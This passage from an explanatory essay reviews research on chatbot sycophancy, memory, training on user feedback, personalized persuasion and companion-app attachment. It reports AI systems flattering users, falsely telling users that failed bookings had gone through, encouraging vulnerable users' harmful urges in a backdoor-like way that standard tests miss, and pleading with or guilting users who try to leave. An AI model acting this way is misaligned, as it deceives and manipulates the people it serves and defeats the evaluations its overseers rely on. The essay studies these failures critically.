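| Retraining | Ratings from many users | Until a later version replaces it | No, it is enough that training rewards approval |

### The next reply

A model can infer from a single message how welcome a correction would be. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models without any personal information, the models wrongly agreed with 34.2% of messages from simulated users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% from those who seemed open to it. The models therefore gave less help to the users who most needed prompting to question themselves. No one had asked the models to treat these users differently, and a user who reads only their own conversation can't tell that a more open-minded person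 would have received a different answer.

A system can also respond to things the user never wrote. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people in virtual reality headsets argue with GPT-4 Turbo about everyday subjects such as social media and the cost of living. In two of each person's four conversations, the headset sent the chatbot changes in heart rate and pupil size after every turn. The chatbot had instructions to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and not mention the signals. Participants learned about the sensing only halfway through the experiment.

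Before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with the signals and 2.33 without them. Once they knew, the difference shrank to a third of a point. But the informed conversations always came last, so the difference may have shrunk because people were tired of arguing. Over all four conversations, people moved toward the chatbot's position 53% of the time with the signals and 26% without.

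The experiment is small, and it doesn't show that the chatbot read anyone's emotions correctly. Switching off the signals also removed the chatbot's instructions to think about the person's state, so either change could have caused the difference. The chatbot also asked fewer questions when it had the signals (about 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% without them), and a more assertive chatbot might be more persuasive with anybody.

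### The whole conversation

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of longer exchanges in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. They collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot use from 38 American students, who sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models each student's history, followed by ten personal dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum. The forum's readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong in all ten. The researchers counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the writer had done anything wrong.

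Without conversation history, between 30% and 73% of replies were sycophantic, depending on the model. Adding a student's real conversations raised the rate by 25 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout and 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 4 for GPT-4.1 Mini and 2 for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5.1's rate did not change significantly. The Llama figure is the least reliable because that model produced gibberish with more than a third of the histories, which the researchers had to exclude.

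Some of the increase did not depend on the student, since filling the context with unrelated, machine-written conversations raised the rate by 15 points in Llama and 9 in Gemini. Long neutral text slightly lowered agreement in the Meta study, so the effect of length alone seems to vary with the model and the text.

Jain and colleagues found clearer signs of adaptation to the person when they asked two models to explain government policies. The explanations shifted toward a student's politics only if the model could infer those politics, and then by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. This is harder to notice than flattery because a student who reads one explanation of a tax policy has no second version to compare it with, and the explanation may contain nothing false.

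### Memory across sessions

Jain and colleagues also condensed each history into a short profile like those memory software stores. The profile had a much larger effect than the full conversations on three of the five models. Sycophantic advice rose by 45 points in Gemini, 33 in Claude and 16 in GPT-4.1 Mini, while Llama and GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. But the profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and the researchers suspect that the instruction mattered more than the facts about the student.

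*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial memory products, Mem0, MemOS and Zep. A language model played a user who expressed a plausible mistake in a short conversation with an assistant, and the memory product saved what it selected as important. A model then answered a question on the same subject with the saved memories in its context. The study measured how often a model that had first given the right answer switched to an answer that fitted the user's mistake.

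When GPT-5.2 received the whole earlier conversation, it switched its answer on 5.7% of moral questions. When it received memories instead, it switched on 18.1% with Zep, 34.3% with MemOS and 41.2% with Mem0. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 1.6% with the conversation to 40.2% with Mem0. The effect was much smaller on science and medicine questions, where GPT-5.2's rate rose from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%.

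Mem0 did more damage despite supplying less information, little more than one short note per moral question. Bensal and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the software saving the user's opinion but tending to drop the assistant's correction. When they made the assistant more critical of the mistake, Mem0's rate barely changed, from 43.7% to 42.1%. Zep kept more of what the assistant said, and its rate fell from 24.8% to 15.7%. When the user conceded the point, Mem0's rate dropped to 6.9%.

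In the story of the two sisters, the app saved Tess's remark that Ruth was the favorite child. Suppose the chatbot had answered at the time that children often misjudge this, and Tess had not replied. Software like Mem0 might have saved her remark but not the chatbot's answer. The later message about Ruth's character would then have relied on a one-sided record, which would have been an unplanned step toward escalation.

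The 41% needs two qualifications. A model may treat a stored moral opinion as a value the user wants respected, which is less clearly a failure than accepting a false statement about medicine. Memory also helped when the user had been right, moving models from a wrong answer to the correct one on 72% to 87% of moral questions and about 40% of scientific ones. Memory seems to pull the model toward the user's view, whether or not that view is correct. Keeping the assistant's turns, or saving a summary of the whole exchange, substantially reduced the sycophancy without making the system worse at recalling facts.

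Besides stored opinions, *PersistBench* (2026), a test of when models should disregard old memories, covers models that flatter a user's sense of identity and models that defer to expertise the user once claimed. *OP-Bench* (2026) includes cases where the model confirms a memory it doesn't have. If Tess wrote "as I told you, Ruth never visits," an app with no record of this might agree that she had said so.

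How much a user's profile increases unwarranted agreement depends a good deal on the product's design. In the Meta study, the increase ranged from 0.3 points in Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile had little effect. The average effect shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the question, so a company could reduce the problem partly by deciding when to supply the profile.

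### Retraining on user feedback

The slowest form of adaptation happens when a company uses its users' ratings to train the next version of its model. These ratings are free, unlike those from professional raters. They also let the model learn what pleases each kind of person, because a user's conversation reveals something about the user. A model trained on paid ratings can learn only what pleases raters in general, because it usually has no information about the rater who will judge its reply.

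Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, gave an early demonstration of where this could lead. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their test situations. They then repeated the following loop:

1. The model answered opening messages that another AI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had written. There were about 128,000 of these in all, some with a description of the user.
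2. In two of the four settings, a simulated user wrote back and the conversation continued for another turn.
3. A language model playing the user scored how satisfied that user would be with the replies.
4. The researchers treated the highest-scoring conversations as thumbs up and the lowest-scoring ones as thumbs down.
5. An algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization made replies like the first group more probable and replies like the second less probable.
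6. The updated model had new conversations, and the loop continued until the scores stopped rising.

Unlike ordinary RLHF, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization needs only individual replies marked good or bad, which is the form users' ratings take.

| Setting | What pleased the simulated user | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk about a problem such as drinking or theft | Support for giving in to the urge | Encourage it, sometimes with advice on how to go about it |
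| Booking a flight, hotel, table or event, where the booking tool always fails | Not hearing about the error | Say that the booking went through, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on whether to try something harmful, such as gambling | Having tried it and enjoyed it, which raised later ratings | Leave out the risks so that the user would go ahead |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user's views | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

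The model varied its replies at random, and training reinforced the variations that pleased the simulated users. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on, though nobody had instructed the model to manipulate anyone. Each version started from the previous one, so mild encouragement in one round made stronger encouragement easier to reach in the next. Manipulation can therefore escalate across versions of a model without any single user causing it.

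In the first runs, every simulated user rewarded bad behavior. This is unrealistic for therapy, because most people with a drinking problem would probably think less of a chatbot that told them to have another drink. The researchers therefore divided the users in the therapy setting into two groups. Users whose descriptions suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot rewarded encouragement, while those whose descriptions suggested independence rewarded good advice.

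Even when only 2% of users were in the vulnerable group, the model learned to recognize them and encouraged their harmful urges, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also gave different answers to two users who were almost identical except for those character traits. The result held even when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility. Training for approval produced this targeting because no other behavior could have earned good ratings from both groups.

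### Why tests missed it and remedies backfired

Williams and colleagues tested their models on two of the sycophancy tests that Sharma and colleagues had published and a standard test for toxic language. The scores often barely changed, even for models whose simulated users had all rewarded bad behavior. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no differently from the original model.

Targeted behavior is hard to catch this way. General tests seldom include a lonely person who relies on the chatbot, so they lack the cues that trigger the behavior. Even in a test with a realistic mix of users, the behavior would appear in at most one conversation in fifty, too few to change the average score much. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a model shows only in response to a particular trigger. Attackers usually plant backdoors on purpose, but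 here user feedback created one, and the trigger is a type of person.

They tried two remedies. The first was to mix conventional safety examples into every round of training. Even when these examples made up three quarters of the data, they did little to stop the harmful encouragement in therapy conversations. But they improved the models' scores on the general tests, so a developer relying on those scores would have concluded that the remedy had worked.

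In the second remedy, another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and removed harmful ones before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had gone through. But training still reinforced harmful conversations that the filter missed, and the chatbot learned to discourage people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A traveler discovers a false claim at the airport, but someone who has been talked out of a trip may never find out why.

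The demonstration has serious limits. The main model was small even for 2024. The researchers found similar results in Google's Gemma 2 models, but the largest of those is also modest by current standards. All the users were simulated, and the researchers decided what they would reward. They describe the setting in which people enjoy the harmful activity as unrealistic. Conversations lasted only one or two turns, and training on conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable to show any clear increase in harm. In response to concerns about realism, they argue that the result requires only a small minority of users to reward bad behavior. This seems plausible, but a commercial developer combines users' ratings with many other signals, which could outweigh the ratings of a small group.

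### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI made a change of roughly this kind to ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the change, an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with more recent training data and changes to memory. OpenAI released it in stages on April 24 and 25.

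The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, and the rollback took about a day.

OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company noted that users' ratings can favor agreeable replies. It believed that memory made the problem worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a general effect. A few days earlier, in a shorter statement titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Both statements are the company's own explanations of a complicated update, and it published no experiment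 that removed only the ratings.

OpenAI's checks failed for reasons similar to those in the laboratory. The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests required before a release measured sycophancy. A small group of users seemed to like the new version in a trial, but OpenAI judged the trial by ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and an overly agreeable model would probably do well on all of these. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, which it later called "the wrong call." Afterward it promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch.

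The episode shows that users' ratings can contribute to sycophancy in a real product without anyone intending it. It does not show that the model targeted particular users. The flattery was so widespread that the company noticed within days, whereas the model in the 2% result treated nearly everyone well. An update that produced such a model would have drawn far fewer complaints, and the people affected might not have complained.

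Later research helps somewhat in judging how common the underlying pressure is. Chatbot Arena voters judge replies to their own questions, so their votes are closer to a product's user ratings than hired raters' votes are. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that these voters' preference for agreeable replies rose from 7.8 points when little was at stake to 16.3 when a lot was. In Anthropic's data from paid workers, the preference fell from 12.5 points to 2.9 as the stakes rose. The researchers did not train a model on either set of votes. In their experiment with AI graders, however, the gap was only 0.3 points after ten of the thousand training steps and later grew to about three, so a small bias in a reward can build up over training.

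### Does tailoring make a chatbot more persuasive?

The systems discussed so far shift toward the user's views, whereas a campaign or an advertiser wants to change what the user thinks. The evidence is mixed on whether knowing someone's personality or politics makes a chatbot much better at changing their mind, as many people fear.

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found that tailoring messages to people made them more persuasive. ChatGPT wrote short messages for particular kinds of people, such as an iPhone ad for extraverts or a climate speech for people who value loyalty. Across four studies with 1,788 participants, 20 of the 33 effects tested were significant in the expected direction. Telling people that an AI had tailored the ads to personality did not significantly weaken the effect. *The persuasive effects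 of political microtargeting*, a study of ten real Facebook ads, also found that people rated ads as more persuasive when the ads matched their own openness to new experiences.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate a social or political question live with either another person or GPT-4. They gave some of the opponents the participant's age, gender, education, job status, ethnicity and party. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that a participant would agree more with their opponent after the debate were 81.2% higher than with a human opponent who lacked it. Without the information, GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive than a human. Human opponents were no more persuasive with the information than without it.

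In the largest experiment, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about political issues. Personalization increased persuasion by an average of only 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no method of personalizing added more than one point. Instructing the model to supply facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with simply instructing it to persuade.

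In an experiment with 407 people, tailoring backfired. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked participants whether an imaginary city should adopt a flood-protection budget that experts recommended. An assistant running on GPT-5.4 then argued against the experts. It was most persuasive when its tone was neutral and it did not refer to the person. Explaining the same arguments through someone's job or hobbies made it less persuasive, and so did a warm tone, but combining the two made it about as persuasive as the neutral, untailored version.

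These results conflict less than they seem, because the experiments compared different things. Most of the studies by Matz and colleagues compared a message that fitted the reader with one written for the opposite type. They acknowledge that the difference could come from a good match or from an irritating mismatch. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), on appeals for charitable donations, suggests that mismatches matter. Wrongly personalized appeals did worse than generic ones in both of its studies, while correctly personalized appeals did better than generic ones in only one. In their last study, Matz and colleagues compared tailored ads with generic ones. Readers of the tailored ad for a weekend in Rome were willing to pay $117 more for the trip, but tailoring an ad for sneakers had no significant effect.

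Yazan and colleagues describe another case in which a comparison group changed the conclusion. Lin and colleagues ran three experiments on political persuasion in which every participant talked to a personalized chatbot, and personalization appeared to be the chatbot's most effective strategy. A fourth experiment added a group without personalization, and its results did not differ significantly from those of the personalized group.

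The experiments also differed in what they measured and how they tailored messages. Matz and colleagues mostly asked how persuasive a message seemed, and found weaker effects when they asked how much people would pay. An analogy from someone's hobby, as in the flood experiment, doesn't give them a new reason to agree, but a chatbot that knows a person's politics can choose an argument they haven't already rejected.

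The most important difference may be how much information the chatbot could get about the person during the conversation. In the debates, GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each of three stages, so much of its information about the person came from the profile. The British conversations averaged seven turns, and people explained their views as they went. Even the "unpersonalized" chatbot was responding to the individual, so a profile could add little. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that a conversation changed opinions 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message from the same model. Part of this advantage could come from adaptation, but a conversation also takes longer and contains more information, and the comparison does not separate these effects.

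The same project provides the best evidence from real people that a system can learn what persuades them. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a model that predicted, at each turn, how much a reply would change someone's opinion. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the best prediction. This made two open models 2.32 points more persuasive, but commercial models only about 0.6 points more persuasive. The smaller open model, which can run on a laptop, became about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. Across the project, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. That supports the second half of premise 2, since the claims that persuaded people were often false.

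How much adaptation increases a chatbot's influence depends on the kind of adaptation. Giving a chatbot a list of someone's traits seems to add little persuasive power when it is already talking to them. Training it on people's reactions adds more, although the model tested learned from thousands of people, not from one person's history. There is stronger evidence that systems drift toward telling users what they want to hear than there is for either of these effects. None of the persuasion experiments followed someone who had confided in the same chatbot for months, so they can't rule out that a long private history adds more persuasive power than a list of traits.

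### Good teachers adapt too

Adapting to a person is not a problem in itself. Teachers and therapists do it constantly, and few people would call that manipulation. A teacher who notices that a student understands fractions better with money than with slices of pizza has also learned what works on that student. Andriella and colleagues warn that personalized robots could manipulate people and erode their autonomy, but they also report clear benefits in healthcare and education.

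Adaptation should be judged by the goal it serves. The teacher keeps the example with money only if the student can then solve new problems alone. A therapist may wait for the right week to mention a client's drinking, but does mention it, even though the client won't enjoy the session. The model in the 2% experiment, like a good therapist, identified the people who were too dependent and easily led. A therapist would take extra care with them, but the model encouraged them to drink because they rewarded it for doing so.

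A kind intention is not enough, however. When Williams and colleagues let one of their trained models write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at a reply, but it shows how easily a caring explanation can accompany bad advice. And since influence can be manipulative even when it benefits someone, the relevant goal is to help the user see the reasons and judge them, as the teacher does, and not simply to benefit the user.

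The goal also has to be the one that training rewards, which may differ from the one a company announces. In April 2025, OpenAI wanted a helpful model, but the ratings it added to training measured whether people were pleased. A tutor whose pay depended on how much a child enjoyed each lesson would have a similar reason to set easier problems, but the child would eventually take an exam written by someone else. If Tess's app learned only from her ratings, nobody but Tess would check its advice about Ruth, and she is the person training would teach it to please.

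## Third condition: the user has time, confidences and feelings at stake

By the eighth week of the quarrel with Ruth, Tess has spent more than fifty evenings with the app, paid for two months of it and told it things about her childhood that nobody else knows. She has grown fond of it and, with its help, developed a theory of why Ruth behaves as she does. Tess would lose much more by deleting the app than someone who installed it yesterday. Premise 3 of the central argument is that the prospect of such losses makes a chatbot harder to doubt or leave.

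The money and evenings she has spent on the app are gone whether she stays or leaves, so they give her no good reason to stay. If she left, she would lose the benefit of the app's stored memories, since another chatbot would start without them. Her affection also makes leaving painful. And if she decided that the app had misled her about Ruth, she would have to face the message she has already sent. Some reluctance to leave is reasonable, as it would be for a patient leaving a doctor of ten years.

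Companies can remind users of what they stand to lose. In a 2025 message, Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, warned people who were deleting their accounts that they would lose everything, including "the love that we shared" (quoted in Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*).

### How investment could strengthen later influence

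Long before modern chatbots existed, psychologists described several mechanisms that could make an invested user easier to influence. Researchers have tested only some of them on chatbot users.

People tend to act consistently with their earlier commitments. In a 1966 experiment by Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser, a caller asked Californian housewives a few questions about household soaps. Three days later, the caller asked to send five or six men to the house for two hours to list everything in the cupboards. Of the women who had answered the first questions, 53% agreed, compared with 22% of women who received only the second call. Freedman and Fraser suggested that doing a small favor changes how people see themselves. Similarly, once Tess has accepted that Omar doesn't know the whole story, it may seem natural to her not to show him a message.

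The evidence on chatbots is thin. *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) partly reproduced the experiment with software agents, which is weak evidence about people. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) offers more relevant evidence from conversations in which people thought through their plans with a chatbot. Their certainty rose slightly from the first turn to the last, from 4.11 to 4.32 on a five-point scale, and 55% of the exchanges in which the chatbot asked a second time ended in a commitment. But thinking something over can make people surer without any pressure, and the analysis did not test whether an early commitment made a later one easier.

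People are also reluctant to waste what they have spent. Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer demonstrated this sunk cost effect in 1985 by giving discounts to randomly chosen buyers of theater season tickets. In the first half of the season, people who paid full price used about 4.1 tickets, compared with 3.3 for those with a discount, although everyone held the same tickets. By analogy, Tess might keep consulting the app because stopping would mean admitting that the fifty evenings she spent on it were a mistake.

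This remains an inference for chatbot users, and simulated users cannot help test it. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested the language model gpt-oss-120B on sunk cost problems with varied labels, subjects and personas. The model showed no sunk cost effect in any version, whereas the effect in people is around 35 percentage points.

The evidence for politeness and reciprocity is better. In 1971, Dennis Regan found that people bought about twice as many raffle tickets from a stranger who had just brought them a Coke as from one who hadn't. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues showed that people rated a computer more kindly when it asked for the rating itself than when another computer asked. In 2000, Youngme Moon found that people confided more in a computer that first offered information about itself. The computers in these studies were far less humanlike than a companion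 app, so people's politeness and reciprocity toward a machine do not depend on a convincing imitation of a person.

Attachment is a bond with a particular individual. John Bowlby developed attachment theory in the 1960s from observations that young children seek out one caregiver when frightened, explore more confidently when that person is near and protest when separated from them. Cindy Hazan and Phillip Shaver extended the theory to adult love in 1987. An attached user might turn to the chatbot for comfort after a quarrel that its own advice had made worse. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) argues that people want to care for companions as well as rely on them, which would make a plea such as "I need you" more effective. Researchers studying Claude conversations have identified attachment as a risk factor. Trials have measured attachment to chatbots but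 did not test whether attached users are easier to mislead.

The last mechanism is the loss of other people to consult. In the 1950s, Solomon Asch had people judge the lengths of lines after a group of actors unanimously gave a wrong answer. People often went along with the group, but a single ally who answered correctly cut their errors to about a quarter of the previous level. Omar could have been that ally for Tess. The comparison is loose because a chatbot is one voice, not a crowd. The claim that losing a friend's opinion makes a chatbot more persuasive is still only an inference.

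### Goodbyes on companion apps

A goodbye is a useful moment to study because the user has already decided to leave. In 2025, Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied how companion apps respond to one. They opened new conversations on six popular apps, exchanged four messages with the chatbot and sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now." They did this 200 times on each app, or 1,200 times in all, and two people classified the replies.

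Five of the six apps used at least one manipulative tactic in 37% of their replies. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz, with Replika at 31% and Character.AI at 26.5%. The sixth app, Flourish, focuses on mental health and never used one. Including Flourish, the rate across all 1,200 farewells was 31%.

The researchers distinguished six tactics. The most common, used in 34% of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the chatbot would suffer (21%), pressed for an answer (20%), hinted at something the user would miss (16%), described physically holding the user back (13%) or carried on as if the user had not said goodbye (3%). Some replies combined tactics. The replies came after only four exchanges, so the apps did not need a long relationship with the user before using these tactics.

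Three experiments with American adults tested the effects of these replies. (The reported total is 3,300 people, but the analyzed samples add up to 3,458.) In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a companion running on GPT-4 and then chose a goodbye message. The companion answered with a neutral farewell or one of five tactics from the audit, and people could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In the last experiment, another 1,137 people read an imaginary exchange containing one of these replies or a neutral one, and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

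| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Seconds spent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "You're just going to leave? I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
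| Grabbing the user's arm, with "No, you're not going" | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |

All five tactics significantly increased engagement. Hinting that the chatbot had one more thing to say had the largest effect, and the researchers' figure of up to 14 times more engagement after the goodbye comes from this tactic. The ratio is so high partly because hardly anyone wrote anything more after a neutral farewell. The hint kept people about 80 seconds longer.

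### Why people stayed

De Freitas and colleagues asked people how they had felt just after the reply, and used a statistical model to estimate which feelings accounted for the extra engagement. Enjoyment, which would have been an unobjectionable reason to stay, explained none of the effects. Curiosity helped to explain the effect of the hint. Anger helped to explain why people wrote more messages and words after every tactic, but not why they stayed longer, which suggests quick retorts such as "Are you threatening me?" In the second experiment, people who received the hint after a 15-minute chat rated their enjoyment at 57 out of 100 and their curiosity at 68, compared with 58 and 52 for those who received a neutral farewell.

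People made these ratings after they had finished talking, so these may be after-the-fact explanations of their behavior. But the messages they wrote during the conversations were consistent with the ratings. The researchers read 250 conversations in which someone had answered a manipulative reply. Three quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% answered politely. One person kept reassuring a chatbot that claimed to fear being alone, and added, "You take care of yourself too." These replies support the idea that the politeness mechanism also applies to chatbots. Guilt did not explain the participants' behavior, perhaps because they had known the companion for only 15 minutes.

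The second experiment, with 1,160 people, varied the length of the earlier conversation. The hint worked as well after five minutes as after 15, so this kind of influence does not require deep investment. Premise 3 says only that investment makes leaving harder, and the experiment was a weak test of that, because 15 minutes is a very small investment and even a stranger can arouse curiosity by mentioning a secret. The pleading reply seems more likely to depend on a relationship, so it might work on Tess but fail on a newcomer. The researchers did not vary the length of the conversation for that reply.

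The last experiment shows why a company might prefer the gentler tactics. Pleading and grabbing made people much more inclined to quit, criticize the app to others and hold the company legally liable. The hint had no significant effect on any of these. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that its friendly tone conceals the manipulation. Yet people rated all five tactics, including the hint, as more manipulative than the neutral reply. They may have recognized the hint as manipulative and not minded much, or the direct question about manipulation may have made them notice something they would otherwise have missed.

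### Weeks of daily use

Longer trials can show whether attachment grows. In the best-known one, Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

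These random assignments had no significant effects on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who used the chatbot more did slightly worse on all four, but they chose how much to use it, so heavy use might have made them lonely, or loneliness might have led them to use it heavily. The study also had no group without a chatbot.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Overall, Replika had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Among those who answered a follow-up survey four weeks after the trial, 62% of the games group had continued playing, while 22% of the Replika group had continued chatting.

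This counts against the view that companion apps are addictive by nature, and it suggests that three weeks of effort alone do not make people attached to a chatbot. However, the participants had little of their own at stake. The researchers paid them for their time and asked them not to tell Replika anything sensitive, and they had not been looking for a companion. The comparison was also with Wordle, which is unusually habit-forming.

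Earlier trials also disagree about attachment. According to Guingrich and Graziano's review, 118 people talked to Mitsuku, an older chatbot, seven times over three weeks, and they liked it and confided in it less as time went on. In a five-week study by Mohit Chandra and colleagues, people who used modern chatbots for emotional conversations became more attached but not more dependent. The newer systems are much better at conversation, which may explain some of the difference.

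The largest trial distinguishes enjoying a chatbot from wanting it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a version of Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking." The most relationship-seeking version joked, claimed feelings and showed interest in the person, while the least was cold and formal.

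At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, this advantage had shrunk to four points. People also felt less understood as the weeks passed. Yet their sadness at the end of conversations grew by about two points a week, and slightly faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Those versions also left people more interested in having an AI companion in future. At the end of the study, 44% of participants took extra time to say goodbye to their chatbot, and their odds of doing so were about twice those of a separate group who had used it only once.

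Most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose access. It could be attachment that had built up unnoticed, or just a normal response to an ending. Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of people had come to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Some would fit this pattern by chance, so the figure means little without a comparison between versions. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, about one more fitted the pattern. When relationship-seeking was combined with emotional topics, it was about one more for every 11.

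The effect of warmth on attachment peaked at a moderate setting, and the most effusive version put people off. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was already a little over halfway to that peak. Giving the model a memory of earlier conversations had few effects, which is surprising given how much stored profiles can increase sycophancy. Relationship-seeking versions seemed more personalized even without memory, so a warm manner may make people feel known when the system has no information about them.

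The trial's closest measure of influence was reliance, which combined wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot, acting on its advice and using its information. People assigned to emotional topics relied on it more than people assigned to politics, and the gap grew from seven points in the first week to ten in the fourth. People can act on advice about their own lives more easily than on a debate about policy, which explains why there was a gap but not why it grew. The emotional group also rated their conversations as less helpful, so they may have relied on the chatbot more despite valuing it less. Because the model had no hidden objective, the trial cannot show whether their reliance would have made them easier to manipulate.

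### Loneliness as cause and effect

Outside experiments, people choose how much to invest in a chatbot, and those who invest the most were often already struggling. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes interviews with 18 users of AI companions, who often reported turning to them during loneliness, grief or the breakdown of a relationship. A later survey would find these people attached to a chatbot and unhappy, even if the chatbot had only helped them.

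In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year and found signs of influence in both directions. People who felt less socially connected later used chatbots more for company. Those who used chatbots more for company later reported more emotional isolation on a single question, but chatbot use did not predict a decline on a broader measure of social connection. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory, and PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* notes that the data are observational and self-reported.

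Other studies try to separate the two by comparing similar people. The HIIT researchers matched Replika users on Reddit with comparable non-users. Over time, the Replika users wrote more about their relationships, but their posts also contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. Matching makes the comparison fairer, but it can't account for events that people didn't post about, such as a breakup. In a survey of 404 regular users of companion chatbots, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes found that neuroticism, social network size and problematic use directly predicted loneliness, but the amount of use did not.

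How people use a chatbot may matter more than how long they spend on it. PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers analyzed conversations from more than 1,000 Character.AI users and found poor well-being among people with small social networks who used the service to make virtual friends. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* reports that confiding in people usually helps, but confiding in a companion had the opposite effect. The researchers suspect that this is because chatbots cannot confide anything real in return and may respond badly to distress. But people also tend to confide more when they are in trouble, so here too poor well-being may be the cause of the behavior rather than its result.

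Companion apps can also help people. In separate research, De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness. Some users credit a companion with getting them through depression or suicidal thoughts, a benefit that a trial of a few weeks with mostly healthy people could easily miss. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, relationship-seeking versions slightly improved people's mood after each conversation, but the effect faded and their mental health did not improve over the month. In the Replika trial, people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported more benefit to their relationships, but their scores on a separate test of social health did not improve.

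These benefits are consistent with premise 3, since people would be sorry to lose a companion that helps them. A lonely person can gain real comfort from an app and also become easier for it to manipulate. Flourish, which offers company without pleading when someone leaves, suggests that an app can provide comfort without manipulation.

### Three kinds of compulsive use

Shen and colleagues searched Reddit for posts about chatbot addiction and analyzed 334 entries from 14 forums, written by people who felt they could not stop using chatbots. A common theme was the "AI Genie," their term for getting exactly what one wants with hardly any effort. Many people described familiar features of addiction, such as conflict with the rest of their lives and relapse after trying to quit.

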